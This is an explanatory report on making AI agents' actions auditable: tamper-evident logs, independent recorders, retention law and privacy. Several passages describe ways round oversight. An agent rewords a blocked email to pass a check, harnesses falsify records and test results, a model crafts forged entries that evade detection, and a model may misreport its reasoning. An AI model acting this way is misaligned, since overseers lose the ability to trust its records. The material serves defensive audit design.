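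Recorded refusals also change how an auditor interprets the action that followed. *Auditable Agents* describes a policy check that blocks an agent's first email. The agent rewrites the email, gets a person's approval and sends it. If the log omits the blocked attempt, the auditor can't tell an ordinary email from one reworded to get past the check.

A payment service may make a payment and then fail to reply. If the harness retries, both attempts should carry the same request number so that an auditor can tell a retry from a separate payment. The log should also show how many times each approval was used. Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that an agent that retries, or resumes after a crash, can use one approval several times because each attempt gets a new single-use token.

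Reads are easy to leave out of a log because they change nothing. A wrong payment appears on a bank statement, but the log may be the only evidence that someone opened a disciplinary note. In DeputyBench, most violations were reads that the agent made before checking permission.

The log should also record steps that did not happen. If a payment has no approval entry, approval may have been unnecessary, or the logging may have failed. An entry such as "no approval required under rule 6" removes the doubt. *Auditable Agents* suggests marking the start and end of each phase for this reason, but treats measuring such gaps as an open problem.

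### The Copilot audit gap

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's files, and its audit log is supposed to list the files it read. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that the log sometimes left files out. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could cause this just by asking Copilot to summarize a file without including a link to it in the summary. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that Copilot still created an audit entry, but the entry lacked the file's name.

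An employee about to join a competitor could have used this gap to read files without leaving the usual evidence. Microsoft's log records a read through Copilot only as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access, so no other entry would have identified the file. The gap also affected honest users. Korman found it by chance while testing a product, and later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported it a year earlier.

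Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for August 17. It issued no public vulnerability number and told Korman it had no plans to notify customers, so a company searching its older logs might not know that file names could be missing. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, and the log entry listed the files Copilot had consulted. The known trick failed in that single test, but the log could still be incomplete in other cases.

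An instruction about the answer changed what the log recorded, which suggests that the software built the entry from the links in the answer. It is safer to write the entry when the document store releases the text, before the model or the user's wording can affect the record.

Logs can also omit changes to an agent's settings. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found four administrative actions that produced no log entries in late August and September 2025, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off its conversation logging, published the changes and then questioned the agent anonymously. Microsoft fixed all four, but logging for two of them later became unreliable again, and in March 2026 its engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.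 A firm can catch such failures by regularly performing each important action in a test account and checking that it appears in the log.

### What existing log formats record

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what running software does. Its generative AI fields cover much of Ana's run, and some products fill them in automatically. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, notes that Anthropic's Claude Code can emit the conversation identifier, model name and tool name this way.

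The table compares OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the common fields Microsoft lists for Copilot, and the design in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

| Part of Ana's record | OpenTelemetry's AI fields | Copilot audit record | Ojewale and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | No dedicated field | Yes | Yes, as "actor" |
| Agent and model version | Yes | Yes | Model and deployment |
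| Prompt and answer | Yes, optional | Message identifiers | Fingerprints, optional preview |
| Retrieved documents | Identifiers and relevance scores | Identifiers, names, sensitivity labels | No dedicated field |
| Permission decision | No dedicated field | Success or failure, and any policy that blocked access | No dedicated field |
| Tool arguments and result | Yes | Plugin name and version only | No dedicated field |
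| Approval | No dedicated field | None listed | Yes, for datasets, releases and similar decisions |

OpenTelemetry's list would let a developer see that the payment tool received account 3141 and reported success, but not that rule 5 held the payment or that a manager released it. A firm can add its own fields for the hold and the release. It also has to turn on recording of prompt text, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes opt-in. OpenTelemetry warns that prompts and answers are likely to contain personal data. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of runs, which is fine for measuring speed but could discard a run that an auditor needs.

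The Copilot record is stronger on access. It shows whether Copilot read, created or changed each file, and whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in that file. The software might well miss the fraudulent email because it contains no planted commands. The record identifies messages but doesn't contain their text, which separate Microsoft tools can display.

Ojewale and colleagues record the model's history, including training, evaluation, deployment and changes to its settings. They also record human decisions, such as approvals and temporary exceptions to a rule, as separate entries, each with an owner, a reason and a scope. In one of their scenarios, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank needs to know which version gave the advice and who approved its release. Ana's record identifies the model only as "assistant version 12", and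 a trail like this would show what that version was. *Auditable Agents* points out that such a trail doesn't cover tool calls, retries or work passed to sub-agents, so a firm would need both kinds of record, linked by the deployment's identifier.

Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the choice of fields matters by running 240 scripted tasks, half of them with a planted fault such as a forged source or a reused approval.

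| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Originating step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's AI fields | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Their full format | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The comparison favors their format because they planted faults in the same places where it keeps records. Their results from removing fields are more useful. Removing the fields that trace which text led to which later step cut the share of faults traced to the right step from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the fields for authorization and the server's cached state instead cut it to 65.0%. For Ana's firm, this supports recording that account 7702 came from email 5120, even though it takes more work than logging the tool call.

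### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the harness can log that text if the provider returns it. Between entries 5 and 6, the model might have written that the email looked fraudulent, or that the registered account would probably get past the gate. The second payment would be the same in either case, but the reasoning about the gate would worry an auditor much more. An investigator can also use the reasoning to find the document that misled the model.

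The model's logged reasoning is only a partial account of why it acted. The model generates this reasoning as it generates any other text, and can leave out something that affected the decision. The fraudulent email can also influence the reasoning. Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so in their design the harness writes the record. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The email could therefore have affected the model's decision even if Ana's log contains no reasoning about the change of bank account.

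The firm should therefore keep the model's reasoning in its own field, labeled as model output, and note whether the provider returned the full text or a summary. If the model writes "the manager has approved this", the auditor still needs entry 7. The field needs the same protection as the prompt because the model may repeat anything it has read, including a colleague's salary.

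## Proving that a log is complete and unaltered

Entry 5 in the record of Ana's payment shows the gate refusing the fraudulent account. If someone deleted that entry, the other eight would still look like the record of an ordinary payment. Software can seal a log so that such a deletion can be detected. But a seal can't reveal that the harness never wrote an entry, so the firm also needs a record from another source.

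### Append-only storage and hash chains

The simplest protection is storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. A database can limit the harness to inserting rows, though the database's owner can lift that restriction. Write-once disks are harder to get around. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one. They cite Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the computer's log.

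A hash chain reveals changes. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Suppose an insider edits the second of three entries, replacing "Manager" with "Director".

| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Recomputed after the edit |
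|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate refused 900 to account 7702 | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | Manager approved 900 to account 3141 | 9ab0 | d273 |
| 3 | Firm paid 900 to account 3141 | 07f5 | b86c |

*The fingerprints are invented and shortened.*

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets d273 for entry 2, but the log has 9ab0. If the insider replaces 9ab0 with d273, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because the software computed 07f5 from 9ab0. If the insider replaces 07f5 as well, the whole chain is consistent again. The auditor can then detect the edit only if they kept a copy of 07f5 where the insider can't reach it.

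### Signatures and disposable keys

Signing the latest fingerprint makes it harder for an insider to rewrite the whole log, because they would also need the private signing key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But the private key is often stored on the machine that writes the log, so an intruder who takes over that machine can sign a forged history.

Schneier and Kelsey's solution, from the late 1990s, replaces the key after every entry:

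A(j+1) = H(A(j))

For each log entry, the machine uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the entry's fingerprint, derives the next key from it and destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in just after entry 500 finds key 501 and can't work backward to key 500. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the starting key, so it can recompute the rest and check every entry. The intruder can delete old entries but can't write replacements that pass the check.

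From that point on, the intruder controls what the machine logs. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey warned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

### Finding one entry among a million

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor must recompute every later fingerprint up to the latest trusted one. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The software computes a fingerprint of each entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, the root, remains.

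With eight entries, proving that entry 3 is present takes three extra fingerprints: those of entry 4, of entries 1–2 and of entries 5–8.

h(3–4) = H(h(3), h(4))
h(1–4) = H(h(1–2), h(3–4))
root = H(h(1–4), h(5–8))

If the result matches the trusted root, entry 3 is in the log. Each extra fingerprint doubles the number of entries the proof can cover, so 20 fingerprints are enough for a million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

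Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted the Merkle tree to logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one event is present, while their prototype needed 3 KB. The tree can also produce a short proof that Friday's log still contains everything in Monday's log, unchanged. Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes undetected unless auditors request these proofs. Auditors also need root hashes that the log's owner can't replace without being noticed.

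### Publishing a fingerprint outside the firm

One way to protect a root is to print it in a newspaper. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has since 1995 used a hash chain based on 1991 work by Haber and Stornetta, and the chain's current fingerprint has appeared in the *New York Times*. A dishonest insider can't change the copies already in libraries, and readers learn nothing about the documents from the fingerprint.

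A firm can also send the root to a timestamp service, which signs it together with the current time. Another option is a transparency log, a Merkle tree that anyone can inspect, like those already used for website certificates. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) explains that someone holding a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't provide that proof, the failure is evidence against the operator.

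Publishing a root protects only the entries already in the log. If the firm publishes one hourly, on the hour, an intruder who gains control at 09:50 can rewrite, undetected, the entries added to an ordinary hash chain since 09:00.

### Whether a blockchain adds anything

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) publishes log fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The system chains an agent's log entries, builds a Merkle tree for each batch of typically 100 entries, and puts one 32-byte fingerprint per batch on the ledger. Each fingerprint also covers the previous batch's fingerprint, so a missing batch is detectable.

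They tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions and counted how often each design detected it.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle batches | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed only changes to the final entry, which no later fingerprint covers. The simulated attacker evidently didn't recompute the later fingerprints, since that would have hidden changes to any entry. The high scores for the first two designs therefore don't apply to an insider who can rewrite the whole log.

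Recording an entry took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. Publishing fingerprints for 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a network built on top of it, assuming particular fees.

The last row of the table shows what a blockchain can add to a timestamp. Suppose the firm shows its auditor one log and a supplier another. Each log passes its own checks, and a timestamp service would sign both roots without revealing to either party that the other root exists. If the firm publishes its roots on a blockchain, both parties can look up the same list. A transparency log offers the same protection, as would sending every timestamped root to both parties immediately. With a blockchain, the parties also have to know which account belongs to the firm, or it could publish the second log's root from a different account.

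Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is most useful when the parties haven't agreed on whom to trust. They concede that a timestamp or transparency log may be better for parties with an agreed auditor, and that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. They tested neither timestamps nor transparency logs, so their results don't show that a blockchain works better. For invoice 4411, a timestamped root with a copy sent to the firm's outside auditor should be enough. A blockchain may be worth its small cost when agents from different companies deal with each other and the companies share no auditor.

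None of these methods can reveal an action that never reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals.

### A valid seal on a false record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain can detect a false record written by the harness itself. They added a hash chain to aider, a harness for coding agents, and made aider falsify its record during 28 runs. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In the other 14, it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model had never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 records because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

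The team also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had append-only logs written by the software under audit, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen had nothing similar. A language model made these judgments and had to quote the relevant code. Another company's model agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found that no framework met the standard. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, whose records might be better.

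Records can also be incomplete without deliberate falsification. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several together, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Including calls it rejected for other reasons, the records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls and were incomplete for 19 of 28 runs.

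Nearly all the missing calls were ones SWE-agent had refused, rather than completed actions. But an auditor can need a record of refused attempts too, as entry 5 shows. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the team found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

### What careful readers miss

Dai and colleagues then tested whether readers could spot a false record. They altered 115 records by removing, rewriting or inventing one message in each. Models and people read the altered and original records separately.

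| Reader | Altered records called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records. The researchers had refined the alterations until a model shown both copies couldn't reliably pick out the altered one, so clumsier forgeries would be easier to catch. Stronger models might also do better, but a clean omission may leave no clue for any reader to find. Claude Sonnet 5, when asked directly whether a record was faithful, rejected 7 of the 14 aider records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 unaltered ones.

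The models were much better at explaining what had gone wrong in the code, naming the fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated the share of their cited passages that were supported by something beyond the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A firm that asks a model to review its logs could therefore get a correct explanation along with unjustified confidence in the record.

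### A second record outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues recorded both activities from outside the harness. One log held every message between the harness and the model, and the other held every program the agent started and every file it changed. Software then compared these logs with the harness's own record. An event found only in the outside logs had been omitted from the harness's record, and an entry found only in that record had been invented or rewritten.

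On 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and falsely flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The software also reported missing messages in 15 of the unaltered records, but SWE-agent had in fact omitted those messages. The researchers had fixed the rules before the runs and so could not tune them to the results.

The missed rewrite changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness had never sent that output back to the model, so the message log had no copy to compare it with. In an earlier test, on runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the software detected 109 of 115 alterations. Its false-alarm rate is less certain, because the team added some exemptions after reading the records. Without those exemptions, it would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals instead of one.

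The team also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would escape detection. Entries with new text were always caught, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record escaped. The researchers then changed the rule so that each logged message could support only one entry. The revised rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also produced two false alarms on 21 unaltered records from one harness.

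Logging only the model's messages would miss a harness that gives the model and the record the same false result. In one experiment, a modified harness changed failed software tests to passes before the results reached either the model or the record. A recorder that monitored programs had logged the real outcomes, which exposed all 11 false results.

The message recorder added about a millisecond per model call. The outside logs would need enough space for a copy of the harness's record plus 8% of that record's size, but the prototype used more than twice that total. All the tests used coding tasks that took at most seven minutes. A log of local programs and files would not show where a payment went, so Ana's firm needs recorders in other places.

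### Where a second writer can sit

| Second writer | What it sees in Ana's run | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The prompts and the payment the model proposed | Whether the harness made that payment or changed it |
| Model gateway | The same messages, plus Ana's identity | What the harness did next, and model calls that bypass the gateway |
| Payment service | The token, amount, account and outcome | The email that supplied an account number |
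| Authorization server | The permissions it issued | What the assistant did with them |
| Bank | The transfer | Who asked for it and why |

The model provider's copies of model calls are useful because the firm can't edit them. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the outside log exactly. For two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls, so a firm should check how many it can retrieve before relying on them.

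*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show how an auditor can combine several records to test a claim. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one email, and the mail gateway shows that it went out. But the authorization server, which has to issue a permission for each approved email, has no record of a permission for this email. That disproves the claim, provided the server's log is complete. If the server's log for that hour were lost, the auditor couldn't tell whether the email broke the rule.

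To prove a claim about every email, the auditor first needs evidence that some record captured them all. Ana's firm could match every transfer on its bank statement with a log entry, and every logged payment with a transfer. This would expose unlogged and invented payments, but not a payment from a bank account the auditor doesn't know about.

Tool servers could also sign receipts. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt with fingerprints of the input and output. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a transparency log. The harness never holds the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt. But an agent that acts without calling a participating service produces no receipt, and Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to take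 part.

### When writers collude or the agent can reach the log

Comparing two records won't reveal a falsehood that appears in both. An administrator who runs both the harness and the model gateway can rewrite their logs to match. The firm should therefore assign the two systems to different administrators and keep at least one copy of the logs outside its control.

Sello assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest, but that service can only confirm the calls it received. If the harness and the payment service both hide a transfer, an honest mail server's records won't show it, but the bank statement will. An auditor therefore needs an independent record of the specific action being checked.

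Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly record each other's latest fingerprints in their own logs. Someone changing old entries in the harness's log would then also have to change the payment service's log. However, two colluding machines can still write the same false entry from the start.

An agent that can run commands on the machine holding its log might edit the file, stop the recorder or add entries under another program's name. In Dai and colleagues' first runs, the harness had a database credential that would have let it write as the outside recorder, though no harness did so. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave each writer its own credential and blocked every network route except the one through the message recorder. No connection bypassed the recorder in any of the 84 runs.

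Ana's firm could do the same by sending log entries to a separate server where the harness can add entries but not change them. The payment service would write its own log with a different credential and refuse to make a payment if it couldn't save an entry first.

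## How long logs are kept and who may read them

The firm's log server now holds Ana's exact words, the fraudulent email, and an entry revealing that a disciplinary note about a colleague exists. An investigator would like to keep all of this for years, because nobody can predict when a fraud will come to light. If the real supplier complains five weeks after the payment, a log deleted after 30 days will already be gone. Ana and her colleague would probably prefer that the firm store very little and delete it soon.

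### Legal minimums

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires their providers to keep those logs for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organization's control.

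These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. An assistant that pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, but one that ranked job applicants would be.

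Some sectors already have longer periods.

| Rule | Who it covers | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk AI | Six months, from the dates above |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk AI | Six months, from the dates above |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | Six years for the documentation the rule requires |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US securities brokers | Three years for business communications, the first two easily accessible |

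The health rule also requires organizations to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. It doesn't explicitly classify raw access logs as documentation, but keeping them for six years is the cautious choice. Under the brokers' rule, an email that an assistant sends to a client is clearly a business communication, but it is less clear whether an employee's private prompt asking for a first draft is one.

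### Limits under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires and lets an organization keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose lasts. It doesn't set a specific number of days. People can also ask an organization to erase their data, and the organization normally has a month to respond. It may refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

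The two laws conflict less than they seem to. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a baseline for a retention schedule, but Article 26(6) sets that minimum "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. Reading the article as permission to keep every prompt in full for six months would therefore be risky. After the minimum period, the firm needs its own reason to keep the data.

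The chance that evidence might be useful one day is a weak reason to keep it. The firm could instead check how long its past payment frauds took to surface. If nearly all surfaced within four months, that would support keeping the evidence for about six months, but not for ten years.

### What model providers keep

The firm's retention schedule applies only to its own copy of the log. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they usually kept prompts and answers sent through their business APIs for up to 30 days, and Google said 55 days for its paid Gemini API. Each made exceptions for legal demands. Anthropic could also keep content for up to two years if the content broke its usage rules. Providers revise these terms often, so a firm should check its current contract.

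Some business customers can get a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider processes prompts without saving them. Despite the name, these agreements usually still let the provider keep some data.

- **Features that need storage.** Uploaded files, hosted vector stores, batch jobs and fine-tuning data generally stay until the customer deletes them.
- **Safety checks.** A provider may keep the results of automated safety checks, and material it suspects is child sexual abuse imagery. Forrester's account of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes monitored traffic that has to be retained.
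- **Other companies.** A web search service or an outside tool keeps whatever its own terms allow.
- **Theft.** The agreement limits what the provider saves, but an intruder can still copy prompts as they pass through, as in the thefts from OpenRouter's hosting companies.

Zero retention also has a cost for investigators, who can no longer check the firm's log against the provider's copies of model calls.

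### A court order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT could reproduce the newspaper's articles. That made users' conversations potential evidence, and OpenAI was deleting some of them.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and instead asked whether the company could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated May 13, directed the company to preserve and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

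The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, saying that the order forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang denied the request on May 16 in a second *Order*. In June, OpenAI formally objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), arguing that the evidence did not justify such a broad measure.

The court order to save all ChatGPT logs covered temporary chats and API outputs that OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because it had no stored data from them to preserve.

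The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve logs as of September 26, 2025, after 136 days. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The company also had to continue preserving logs for accounts linked to listed web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users were.

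OpenAI may have kept a chat that a user in Ohio deleted in July 2025 because of a copyright lawsuit the user had no part in. Its promise to delete chats was subject to the law, but few users probably expected such a case to suspend it. It is safer for a provider to promise never to store data than to promise to delete it later.

### Twenty million conversations

The next dispute was over who could read the logs. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and provisionally accepted a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then offered to search the sample for relevant conversations instead of handing over the whole sample.

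Wang's *Order* of November 7, 2025 required OpenAI to produce the full sample. Wang found that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details, together with an existing court order restricting use of the evidence, would fail to protect its users. Wang also cited a case against Anthropic in which a California judge had ordered production of a full sample of five million records.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own account, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might support their claim. The answer was that the other conversations mattered too. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that they could bear on OpenAI's fair-use defense, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for.

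District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". OpenAI had relied on an earlier wiretap case, but Stein thought its users' privacy interest was weaker than the one in that case, because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business. On that reasoning, routinely keeping logs helps weaken the privacy argument against disclosing them.

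ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes Wang's March order to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, after a process to protect users' identities. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang put off deciding whether to penalize OpenAI.

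The publishers asked for penalties again on July 9. In their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, including some after the May order. They say OpenAI had to replace about a tenth of the 20 million, partly because it had deleted conversations already chosen for the sample. They also say OpenAI told the court it had no tools for searching its logs when it did. These are one side's claims, and OpenAI did not immediately respond when O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported the motion in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

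Ana's firm is unlikely to face a case of this size, but it could easily have to preserve evidence about one supplier. To do that, it must be able to suspend automatic deletion for chosen runs and find those runs later. Wang had first looked for a narrower solution, and a company that can offer one is better able to resist an order to keep everything.

### Storage for 10,000 staff

Suppose a larger firm has 10,000 employees who each trigger 50 model calls a day, and each call takes up 20 KB in the log.

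10,000 × 50 × 20 KB = 10,000,000 KB = 10 GB a day

Over 180 days, this comes to 1.8 TB. The firm could instead keep only a short entry for each call, with identifiers, decisions and fingerprints but no text. Entries in Shah and Kathrotia's prototype averaged 524 bytes, so at that size one entry per call would total 262 MB a day.

| What the firm keeps | For how long | Total stored |
|---|---|---|
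| Full text | 30 days | 300 GB |
| Full text | 180 days | 1.8 TB |
| Full text | Six years | 21.9 TB |
| Short entries only | Six years | 574 GB |

At two cents per gigabyte per month, 1.8 TB costs $36 a month. Searchable storage costs more, but a firm of this size could still afford to keep everything. The better reason to delete logs is to limit what an intruder can steal. An intruder who copies the whole store gets six times as much text under the 180-day policy as under the 30-day one.

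### Exposed chat logs

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It contained over a million log lines, including chat histories and secret keys that a thief could have used to get into other systems. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. Logging software should remove credentials before it writes an entry, since investigators don't need working keys.

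404 Media reported a larger exposure in February 2026. The researcher who found the flaw estimated that the app Chat & Ask AI had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. A misconfigured database let outsiders make themselves "authenticated" users and read other people's chats. The database evidently checked that users had signed in, but not which messages they were allowed to read.

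Neither exposure required an attack on a model. Both companies had put conversations in an ordinary database and failed to control access to it.

### Redaction and pseudonyms

Redaction removes personal details before the software stores an entry. It works well for details that an investigator will never need, such as a home address in an email signature. But the software has to remove details before anyone knows which ones an investigator will need. If it removes all account numbers, entry 5 in Ana's record will show that the gate refused a payment, but not that the email supplied account 7702.

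OpenAI's first attempt to redact the 20 million conversations went badly. Its AI tool made over 19 billion redactions, which Wang put at more than a thousand per log. In January 2026, Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* that Wang had ordered the company to redo the work and redact less. News Plaintiffs say that the second version still hid some of their own names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles. OpenAI could reprocess its logs because it still had the originals, which a firm that redacts before storage would not have.

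A pseudonym loses less, because the log replaces Ana's name with a code that stays the same across entries. An investigator can follow one person's actions without knowing who it is. The firm shouldn't compute the code by simply hashing her employee number. With 10,000 employees, anyone can hash every number in under a second and see which result matches. It should use a secret key:

code = HMAC(*K*, employee number)

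A separate team holds *K* and identifies a person only when an investigation justifies it. If the firm changes *K* each month, a stolen log reveals less about any one person's habits. However, the investigator then needs that team's help to link Ana's actions in March to those in April.

Replacing users' names with pseudonyms doesn't remove identifying details from what they write. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million web searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and *New York Times* reporters identified a woman in Georgia from hers. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* makes the same objection to relying on anonymization to protect ChatGPT's users. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that Judge Wang counted two safeguards besides the removal of identifying details: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, and the court order restricting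 their use. The GDPR treats pseudonymous records as personal data for as long as someone can link them back to a person.

### Separate stores for text and metadata

The firm can also split each log entry between two stores. One holds the prompts, emails and answers for perhaps 180 days. The other holds a short record for several years, including who acted, which rule applied and which documents were involved. Most readers need access only to the second store.

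In the third year, an auditor could still see that rule 3 blocked a payment because its account number came from email 5120. The auditor couldn't read the email or judge whether a reasonable person would have believed it. If the mail system still had a copy, the auditor could use the fingerprint in the short entry to check whether the text was the same.

Fingerprints of short texts can reveal the text they replace. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a minute. The firm should add a long random number, called a salt, before computing the fingerprint, store the salt with the text, and delete both together. The remaining fingerprint then reveals nothing useful, and a hash chain built from such fingerprints still passes its checks. But deleting the salt also means nobody can use the fingerprint to verify a copy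 found later, so the firm has to choose between keeping that ability and making the number unguessable.

### Keys destroyed on request

If Ana asks the firm to erase her old prompts, deleting the entries would break a hash chain that covers their text. Encrypting each person's text with that person's own key avoids this. The chain covers the encrypted version:

*cᵢ* = Encrypt(*K*_Ana, text of entry *i*)
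h(*i*) = H(h(*i*−1), *cᵢ*)

To erase the text, the firm destroys *K*_Ana. The encrypted entries stay where they are, so every fingerprint still matches, but nobody can read the text. Copies in old backups become unreadable too, so the firm doesn't have to find and edit them. Using a new key for each person each month lets the firm erase text on a schedule. Six months of keys for 10,000 people take up less than 2 MB at 32 bytes each.

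As with encrypted embeddings, erasure works only if every copy of the key is destroyed, including any in backups. Destroying the key also doesn't affect readable copies elsewhere, such as search indexes, debugging traces, embeddings and the provider's records. Regulators may not regard destroying the key as full erasure. France's data protection authority said in 2018 guidance on blockchains that making data inaccessible in ways like this comes close to erasure but is not strictly the same.

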